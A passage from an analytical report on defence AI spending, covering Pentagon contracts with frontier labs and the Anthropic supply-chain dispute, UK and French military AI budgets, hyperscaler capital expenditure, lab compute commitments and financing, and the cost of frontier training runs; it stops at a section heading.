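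The CDAO could not have paid the four companies anything close to $800 million at first, because that would have used almost all of the $811 million in its fiscal 2025 budget lines. Alpha-1, the line that includes purchases of commercial models, had only $48.5 million that year. Alpha-1 received far more in fiscal 2026, but the budget tables do not show how much went to the four companies. Since the agreements began, the office has moved from testing prototypes to offering models across the department through GenAI.mil, so later purchases may not appear under the 2025 agreements.

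Even at the full ceiling of $200 million, each agreement would be small for the supplier. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million in a little over a day. In the same quarter of 2025, when the agreement was new, its revenue was $1.4 billion, and taking in that amount would have needed about 13 days. The Pentagon has therefore become a much less important customer financially, and threatening to cancel such an agreement gives it little leverage.

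### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

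The government argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not be able to forbid lawful uses. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, because a company that can change or restrict a model after selling it might do so during a conflict, when the military could not easily replace the model. The majority of the appeals court accepted the security argument.

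Anthropic argues that a supplier may set terms for its own product, and that the government can buy from someone else if it dislikes them. The company has also argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has not kept up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. It sees the designation as punishment for its views. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

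Whichever side is right, the dispute shows that a military that buys its models can lose one for reasons unrelated to money or technology. Replacing a model also takes time. President Trump's February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The CDAO's existing agreements with three other labs limited the damage. But the security argument that the court accepted could apply to any company that updates or operates its own model for the military, including those three.

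Government-owned data centres would solve only part of this problem. A supplier could not switch off a model running on the Pentagon's own machines, provided the contract let the Pentagon keep a copy, but the Pentagon would still need the supplier for the next version.

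## How much do US allies spend on military AI?

The United Kingdom plans to spend £380 million on AI and autonomy in the financial year 2026/27, and France announced about €300 million a year for its defence ministry's AI agency. Together, these are less than $1 billion a year, a little over half of what the Pentagon AI office's programmes received in fiscal 2026. The British money is mainly for putting AI into weapons, planning and targeting. France has also bought a classified supercomputer where it can train its own models. Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel fund military AI too, so US allies spend more in total than the British and French figures.

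### The United Kingdom

British policy is based on the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), which three outside reviewers led. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations and promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons, and £400 million for a new agency, UK Defence Innovation. The reviewers also recommended a protected Defence AI Investment Fund. In October 2025, defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) said in *Defence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, that the government would announce the fund's scope that autumn in a separate investment plan.

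The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June 2026, ringfences only £100 million over four years, or £25 million a year, for Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which the government calls an "AI investment fund". The taskforce will work in sprints of six to nine months on automating military planning, running swarms of uncrewed vehicles, combining intelligence from many sources, and tracking radio and radar signals in contested areas.

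Another £100 million is for Project FRONTIER and related work. The government describes the project as a source of decision-support software, not as a programme to train frontier models, despite its name. It calls computing power "a critical limiting factor" and wants to expand the project partly for that reason. Even if the whole £100 million went on computing, it would equal less than 0.3 percent of the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for computing. Two smaller projects, £80 million for software to help army commanders and £20 million for underwater surveillance, bring the total for named AI projects to £300 million over four years.

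The plan's table of spending on new technologies gives a much larger figure for "AI and autonomy", about £3.6 billion over four years, which is twelve times the sum for the named projects. Annual spending rises from £380 million in 2026/27 to £700 million, £1.2 billion and then £1.3 billion in 2029/30. Much of the difference is probably AI inside larger programmes, such as the autonomous fighter jets that will fly alongside crewed ones. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, puts spending on military AI systems even higher, at over £5 billion. To reach that figure, the group would have to count AI spending that the government puts under other headings.

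AI contracts are also hard to count. In a second answer to Parliament, Pollard (2026) said that the ministry had awarded two AI contracts since July 2024, but that many other contracts included some AI.

The budget for the Digital Targeting Web has grown since the review, from more than £1 billion to £1.8 billion spread over four years. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, calls the £1.8 billion "additional", but the government's table lists it only as four-year spending, so it may include the earlier promise. Much of the money is for ordinary digital infrastructure, such as a secret-level cloud and better navigation data. British commandos have tested a first version of the network in Norway, and hundreds of soldiers used it in an exercise in May 2026. Funding for UK Defence Innovation has stayed at £400 million a year and covers many technologies besides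 AI.

All of these are plans, and about 70 percent of the four-year total for AI and autonomy falls in the last two years, which leaves it exposed if ministers need to make cuts, as they may. The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, published on 25 November 2026, called the plan a foundation but concluded that the ministry had not resolved how it would deal with emerging cost pressures. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* reported that the government's auditors also expected a "bow wave" of costs. The politicians responsible for the plan also changed during the summer, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting replaced Dan Jarvis, who had signed the plan, as defence secretary. The ministry has until July 2027 to publish its first progress report.

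### France

France has put most of its identifiable military AI money into one organisation, the defence AI agency AMIAD, which Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced in March 2024. According to Research Professional News' *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff*, the agency was to receive about €300 million a year, which would account for all of the €2 billion that the government had already promised for defence AI between 2024 and 2030. That €2 billion also includes the cost of the supercomputer, according to the speaker who introduced AMIAD's director at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, in January 2025.

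The €300 million comes from a 2024 ministerial announcement, and AMIAD's actual spending may be higher or lower. *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense* (Rauch, 2025), a parliamentary opinion on the 2026 budget bill, covers the broader programme that funds defence research and foresight. The bill gave that programme authority to commit €2.75 billion and pay out €2.29 billion. A report by the Sénat, the upper house, puts the part for innovation at €1.4 billion in payments, but this also has to cover quantum technology and hypersonic weapons.

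In October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered AMIAD's supercomputer, Asgard, from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange. (The British Army has an unrelated AI targeting project with the same name.) The ministry wanted to use it to train models and adapt existing ones to military tasks. Asgard entered service in September 2025 at a hardened military site near Paris. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race*, it is for models that cannot leave a secure environment, for example because they learn from classified data.

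The ministry presents Asgard as the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe, a narrow comparison that leaves out company data centres and civilian supercomputers. France's budget also limits how powerful such a machine can be, because the €2 billion has to cover seven years of staff, projects and computing. That total is only about a twentieth of the Pentagon's computing request.

AMIAD's purpose is partly to build up expertise. In an interview with the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, defined sovereignty as mastering the technology through people who know how to develop it. He planned to employ 300 people by 2026, about three-quarters of them in technical jobs. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, similarly says that France aims for AI it controls because it cannot compete financially with the major AI powers. According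 to the defence website Theatrum Belli, a group of French senators judged AMIAD, Asgard and the Pendragon robotic combat unit, due in 2027, insufficient.

### NATO and European Union funds

Allies also fund some innovation jointly. Twenty-four of them are putting about €1 billion over 15 years into the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund that buys stakes in start-ups working on AI, space, energy, new materials and other technologies. NATO's accelerator, DIANA, gives start-ups grants starting at around €100,000 and access to test sites. The EU's European Defence Fund awards about €1 billion a year for research and development across all of defence, and applicants normally need partners in at least three countries. One of its first AI calls for proposals, in 2021, was for "frugal" learning, which trains systems on small amounts of data, whereas frontier labs typically train on very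 large amounts.

These funds help small companies develop products and find military customers. The funds spread their money over many projects, whereas training a frontier model requires a great deal of computing power for a single project.

| Funding | Period | Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI and autonomy | 2026/27 | £380 million | AI and autonomy in new equipment | Planned |
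| UK, AI and autonomy | 2029/30 | £1.3 billion | The same | Planned |
| UK, four named AI projects | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £300 million | AI software, swarms and computing | Planned |
| UK, Digital Targeting Web | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £1.8 billion | Networks, data and some AI | Planned |
| UK Defence Innovation | Each year to 2029/30 | £400 million | Many new technologies | Planned |
| UK, uncrewed systems | July 2024 to December 2025 | Over £450 million | Drones, with any AI inside them | Spent |
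| France, AMIAD | Each year from 2024 | About €300 million | Staff, projects and computing | Planned |
| France, defence innovation | 2026 | €1.4 billion | AI, quantum, hypersonics and others | Budget bill |
| NATO Innovation Fund | 15 years | About €1 billion | Stakes in start-ups, not only in AI | Committed by allies |
| European Defence Fund | Each year | About €1 billion | All defence research and development | Planned grants |

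The rows overlap, so they cannot be added up. Only the drone row records money already spent. It comes from another parliamentary answer, *Autonomous Weapons* (Pollard, 2025).

### Has NATO's spending target moved money towards AI?

In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise core defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2035. The target applies to total spending, so a government can meet it without buying any AI, for example by spending more on tanks, submarines or pensions.

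Britain's defence budget is due to grow by 16 percent in cash terms between 2026/27 and 2029/30. Spending on AI and autonomy is due to more than triple over the same period, rising from 0.6 to 1.6 percent of the budget. Part of that increase may come from how the ministry classifies its projects, because spending on "uncrewed systems", a separate category in the same table, falls by half. Combined spending on the two categories roughly doubles.

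NATO's target probably did not cause the shift. The United Kingdom separately requires at least 10 percent of its equipment budget to go to new technologies, a rule that bears on AI much more directly. Most of the NATO increase is also still to come. The government expects to spend 2.7 percent of GDP on defense in 2027/28 and has left the funding for 3 percent to a later spending review. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, notes recurring doubts about whether the country can move quickly enough to meet its NATO commitments.

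In France, military funding has grown more visibly for drones than for AI. Drones' share of the military budget for 2024 to 2030 rose from 1.25 to 1.92 percent when the government updated it, according to the senators' report. In April 2026 a member of the Assemblée nationale complained that the update provided huge sums for munitions, drones and vehicles but had no dedicated line for AI that helps commanders run operations. The member proposed a fund for such AI, with the money going to the army first. AMIAD's existing budget can still pay for this work.

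### Why pooled budgets would not add up to a training programme

If the United Kingdom and France combined their yearly AI budgets, and the NATO and EU funds put all their money into the same effort, the total would be about $2 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the Pentagon's computing request. Adding other allies would raise the total, but much of the money is already committed to other uses. The British budget, for example, has to pay for the autonomous systems in ships and aircraft that the armed forces' plans depend on.

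Each country also buys through its own system and wants its own industry to benefit. The British government lists AI among the "sovereign technologies" it needs and promises to "buy British by default" in priority sectors. France's arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses so that weapons can use AI from start-ups and AMIAD, as La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported in November. In June, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) announced that defence AI was now an essential security interest. EU law lets governments set aside normal tendering rules to protect such interests, so the decision could help France choose French suppliers.

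Secrecy is another obstacle to a shared training programme, which would need a site and security rules that every contributor trusted. Asgard exists because some French data and models have to stay inside a secure French site. Allies do share some classified systems, but usually for a specific operation or partnership.

US allies also disagree about which countries they want to be independent from. In Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026), France's chief of defence staff argues that the country cannot rely on China or the United States to master its data. France is developing its own command system, Arcadia, as an alternative to American products. The British government, by contrast, calls the United States its closest defence ally and develops military AI with it through AUKUS. NATO adopted Palantir's Maven in March 2025. A French amendment that mentioned this purchase proposed that the Assemblée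 nationale give priority to command software from France or other EU countries, which would also put British products at a disadvantage.

Allies could still pool their resources. The United Kingdom, Italy and Japan are jointly developing a fighter jet through the Global Combat Air Programme, and the jet is at least as sensitive as an AI model. But those governments all needed a new fighter and had agreed on what each would build. Allies have no comparable agreement on a frontier model.

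### Mistral as a European supplier

Allies could avoid most of these problems by buying from a European company instead of training a model together. The obvious candidate is Mistral, which is based in Paris. Private investors and civilian customers help to pay for its models, so defence ministries would not have to cover the full cost. Mistral has also released many of its models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run a model. A ministry with a copy could run the model on its own machines and keep using it even after a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

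The French defence ministry turned to Mistral in January 2026, according to the defence news site Opex360. Mistral (2026) describes joint research with AMIAD on robotics, software that runs inside military equipment, and models that handle images as well as text. Uses already include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling the Pendragon robots, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy director for technology.

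For other allies, though, using Mistral would replace some dependence on the United States with dependence on France. Europe would still not be fully independent, since the most widely used AI chips are American designs. Mistral also has to keep up with richer competitors, and it is not among the five developers with the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's dataset. All five belong to American companies, including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but is owned by Alphabet.

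Mistral's models may be good enough for much of what AMIAD wants, since tasks such as drafting contracts don't require the best model in the world. An ally that needed the most capable model, for example for cyber operations, would probably still have to buy it from an American lab.

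## How much do private companies invest in AI computing?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720–740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026. That is about 16 times the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for AI computing for fiscal 2027, but the companies' total covers their whole businesses, not just AI. The five best-resourced frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's yearly compute bill is six to seven times the yearly cost of the Pentagon's request, if that request is spread over the life of the equipment.

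### Capital expenditure by company

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres, usually in part to rent out computing power. Four of them spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results. The table compares that quarter with the companies' annual results for 2024 and 2025 and with their guidance (their own spending forecasts) for 2026.

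| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83 billion | $131 billion | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $91 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion | About $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **About $250 billion** | **About $410 billion** | **Over $210 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

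Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its figures for 2024 and 2025 are sums of calendar quarters. Its figure for the third quarter of 2026 is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures.

By the end of September 2026, the four companies had spent over $515 billion, about 70 percent of their guidance for the full year. As of early December, Congress had not appropriated any money for the Pentagon's computing request.

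In January the companies' guidance totalled a little over $640 billion. By July, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the previous edition of the same tally, put it at $735–750 billion. The October total is lower mainly because it leaves out about $15 billion of Microsoft leases and because Microsoft cut another $5 billion after suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. Higher prices explain part of the increase since January. Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive.

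Forecasts for 2027 are higher still. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reached a similar figure in June by extending the past trend.

Earlier forecasts were much too low. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a projection that hyperscaler capex would reach $632 billion by 2029, which the companies will pass three years early. Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). The 2027 forecasts are not necessarily too low as well, because they depend on investors continuing to fund the expansion.

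### Why published totals differ

Some totals cover four companies, and others add Oracle, which rents computing to OpenAI among others. FactSet (2026) put the capex of all five at just over $690 billion for fiscal 2026, which is less than the calendar-year total for four. Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ended in June and Oracle's in May, so FactSet's figure leaves out the second half of 2026 for both companies. Those months make a large difference because spending is growing by more than 70 percent a year.

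Leases are the other main cause. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase, because the tenant uses the asset for most of its life, and companies usually count it as capex. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and stays out of capex. In July Microsoft extended the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole expected life but now covers only three-fifths of it, so many of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases. This change alone reduced its 2026 guidance from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its plans stayed the same.

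Some analysts count only cash spending as capex. Epoch AI does this when it compares capex with cash flow, using the purchases of property and equipment reported in company filings. Microsoft's capex for the second quarter of 2026 was $41 billion by the company's own definition, but $35.8 billion counting only cash.

Meta is also having data centres built that barely appear in its capex. It owns a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost a combined $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion or so.

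### How much of the money reaches frontier labs?

None of the four companies publishes the AI share of its capex. Alphabet attributes the "vast majority" of its spending to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments. In the second quarter Amazon spent 89 percent of its capex on its cloud division, AWS, which runs ordinary websites and databases as well as AI. Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its capex that quarter on short-lived equipment, mostly processors, and said its customers use this equipment for both AI and other software. On the rough assumption that three-quarters to nine-tenths of the four companies' 2026 capex is for AI, the AI part comes to $550–660 billion.

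Much of that computing power serves customers and products unrelated to frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that new chips take three months to install, which puts the total in operation at about 16 million. The table compares that total with median estimates for the five best-resourced labs, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

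| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4% |
| **Five labs together** | **6,127,000** | **38%** |

The estimate of the labs' share depends on how quickly cloud companies install their chips. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been working, and the labs' share would be 51 percent, so the share is probably under half. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips.

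Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that runs Gemini models for business customers, and the rest serves outside companies. The other half supports DeepMind and Google's ordinary products. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's AI compute ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These systems use some of the same techniques as frontier models and are very effective at keeping users engaged, so Meta would have a commercial reason to buy chips even if it had no frontier lab. Meta has since moved more of its compute to frontier AI.

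Some of the remaining compute also goes to smaller AI developers, companies that run freely available models, and firms that use AI for biology, robotics, or making images and sound. Counting the compute that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers would raise the labs' share by up to about 5 percentage points.

If 38 percent of the AI part of 2026 capex served the five labs, their share would be about $210–250 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because the two largest independent labs are growing faster than the industry. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. They couldn't outgrow the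 total for long after that, because they could then expand only as fast as chipmakers and builders did.

### What the labs spend on compute

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so their compute bills are a better measure of spending on frontier AI than capital spending by large cloud companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI). That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

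About half of the quarter's bill was for computing that Anthropic rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic's spending therefore overstates how much computing power it gained. In one such deal, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. By comparison, OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2025 was about $16 billion.

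OpenAI expects to spend more than Anthropic in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times what it spent in 2025. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between developing models and running them for users, so only about half of such spending is for research and training.

The labs have also promised to buy far more computing than they now use. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases on 2 November and raised the figure to $900.9 billion in a second amendment eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and about half of the total before the end of 2030. That first year's payments are over 50 percent larger than the Pentagon's computing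 request.

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is in contracts that the company can end or that depend on conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150–175 billion in expected compute payments.

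In September, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article drawing on reporting by The Information, put OpenAI's compute deals at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. Within two months, Anthropic's own figure was over $375 billion higher. Such counts are too incomplete to show which lab has promised to spend more.

The labs' commitments also overlap with those of their suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and some of Alphabet's $924 billion of future purchase commitments will probably pay for capacity that Alphabet rents to Anthropic.

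### Private and military spending compared

The midpoint of the four companies' combined 2026 guidance is $730 billion. That is 54 times the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for AI and autonomy, and 16 times its fiscal 2027 computing request. The table shows how the ratio changes with other measures.

| Private spending | Military spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' 2026 capex, $730 billion | AI and autonomy request for fiscal 2026, $13.4 billion | 54 |
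| Four companies' 2026 capex, $730 billion | AI computing request for fiscal 2027, $46 billion | 16 |
| OpenAI's planned 2026 compute bill, $50 billion | AI computing request for fiscal 2027, $46 billion | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's planned 2026 compute bill, $50 billion | The same request spread over six years, $7.7 billion a year | 6.5 |
| OpenAI's planned 2026 compute bill, $50 billion | Research programmes of the Pentagon's AI office in fiscal 2026, $1.6 billion | 31 |

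The ratio of 54 compares spending on data centres for every purpose with a request that was mostly for drones, so it is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model. The ratio of 16 uses a better military figure, because the $46 billion is for computing. But it compares four companies' entire capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and Meta's advertising systems, with a single government programme.

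Comparing the Pentagon's request with one lab's compute bill avoids that problem, but it is also misleading because the two cover different periods. The request is almost equal to OpenAI's bill, which OpenAI pays every year. The Pentagon asked for its money once, mostly to buy equipment that would have to last. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. Spread over six years, the Pentagon's request comes to $7.7 billion a year. OpenAI's planned bill is 6.5 times that amount, and Anthropic's current rate of spending is about five times that amount.

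Comparing electrical power is a way to check this result that does not depend on how the buyer pays. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, the $33.7 billion of procurement money in the Pentagon's request would buy about 0.9 gigawatts. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, about six times as much. The Pentagon would probably get less than 0.9 gigawatts, because secure sites cost more and part of the money is for small computers in the field.

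These comparisons assume that Congress funds the request in full. The gap is much larger when measured against money Congress has already provided. The research programmes of the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, had $1.6 billion in fiscal 2026, and OpenAI's planned spending on computing is about 31 times that. Since the office spends much of its money on software and data platforms, the gap in computing alone is even larger, at least in the public budget.

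### Can private spending last?

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses produced, but most no longer can. Epoch AI found that the capex of five companies, including Oracle, was growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 percent. The Decoder reported that, if these trends continued, capex would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026.

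The October results broadly fit that projection. Free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Over the previous 12 months, the three companies and Microsoft together had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta reached this point sooner than expected. *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026) had used Epoch AI's trend to project negative free cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in late 2027. A single quarter can exaggerate the problem, though. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall included spending to build up stocks of its own AI chips for sale and the payment of a European Commission fine.

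The companies have turned to investors to fill the gap. By June 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion that year from new shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. Some of the new debt lasts far longer than the chips it pays for. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) cites Meta bonds that run to 2065 and a 100-year note from Alphabet.

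On 19 November the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a study of ten large US technology companies from 2018 to early 2026. Data centre builders relied more on debt as their AI investment approached their operating cash flow, while chipmakers paid for their expansion from their own funds, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

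Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' computing power. It examines Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue at the time, but lenders have since put up nearly $50 billion for projects connected with the plan.

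In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment, and the chip company Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest. Investors were willing to lend $4.5 billion, about an eighth of the total, without Broadcom's protection, but at a higher rate of 8.5 percent.

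A similar arrangement covers $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which leases the buildings and provides them to Anthropic, fails to pay its rent.

These deals support Epoch AI's conclusion that a lab does not need enough cash to buy its own data centres. But they tie the lab's finances to those of its suppliers. Google sells computing to Anthropic and guarantees payments on buildings that Anthropic will use. If Anthropic ran short of money, Google could lose revenue from a large customer and have to honour its guarantees at the same time.

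Whether the labs can keep paying depends on their revenue. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 141 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that its monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. He connects this with falling share prices at smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which have borrowed tens of billions of dollars expecting rapid growth. He also warns that rising interest rates are making such debt more expensive.

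Anthropic would find it hard to cut its costs quickly if its sales fell. Its customers can leave at any time, but its computing commitments would remain (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic acknowledges that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

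Epoch AI's conclusion covers only the near term, and lenders may fund the next round of data centres but lose money on them later. Even if a severe downturn led the four hyperscalers to halve their capital spending, they would still invest about $365 billion a year, or eight times the Pentagon's computing request, and they would keep the data centres they had already built.

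## What does it cost to develop a frontier model?

A training run as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4, the largest on public record, would cost about $0.9 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Developing such a model costs several times as much, because labs use most of their R&D compute for experiments and other work before the final run. A new entrant training one model of this size a year would need about $7.5 billion annually. Matching the best models of late 2026 would probably cost more.

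### The cost of one training run

The final training run is the single large computation that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate the cost of such runs with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the rated peak in operations per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice. The figure 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

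Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 has a rated peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With 30 percent utilisation and a price of $2 an hour, the calculation is:

- 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07×10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour
- 5×10²⁶ ÷ 1.07×10¹⁸ ≈ 470 million chip-hours
- 470 million × $2 ≈ $0.94 billion

A lab with 100,000 H100s would need about 195 days. The H100-equivalent is based on the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, so a lab that could train in 8-bit at the same utilisation would need half the chip-hours.

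Denain and Wu give plausible ranges of 15–35 percent for utilisation and $1.50–3.00 for the hourly price. The table applies those ranges to the same run.

| Utilisation | $1.50 per hour | $2 per hour | $3 per hour | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion | 390 days |
| 30% | $0.70 billion | $0.94 billion | $1.40 billion | 195 days |
| 35% | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion | 167 days |

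The highest cost is almost five times the lowest, although the model and the chips are the same. Low utilisation also makes the run too long. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. At 15 percent utilisation, a lab would need about 142,000 chips to finish in nine months.

The price of $2 an hour is realistic for a large, long contract but low for a buyer who needs chips quickly. H100 rental prices had risen by 40 percent by spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article for the computing marketplace Akash, puts most on-demand rentals of a single H100 at $2–7 an hour and cites a market median of $3.39. At that median, the run would cost $1.6 billion.

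Newer chips have become much more expensive to rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median posted price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100 and some weaker models, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Newer chips do more work per hour, so their cost per operation has risen less than their hourly price suggests.

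Owning chips can be cheaper than renting them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. Running a data centre costs about $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's financial data, and New Carlisle has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If the equipment ran constantly for six years, an hour on one H100-equivalent would cost about $1.10, and the training run would cost about $0.5 billion. A defence ministry's costs could be higher, because Amazon saves money by designing its own chips and a ministry might have weeks with nothing to train.

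### The largest runs and how fast their cost is growing

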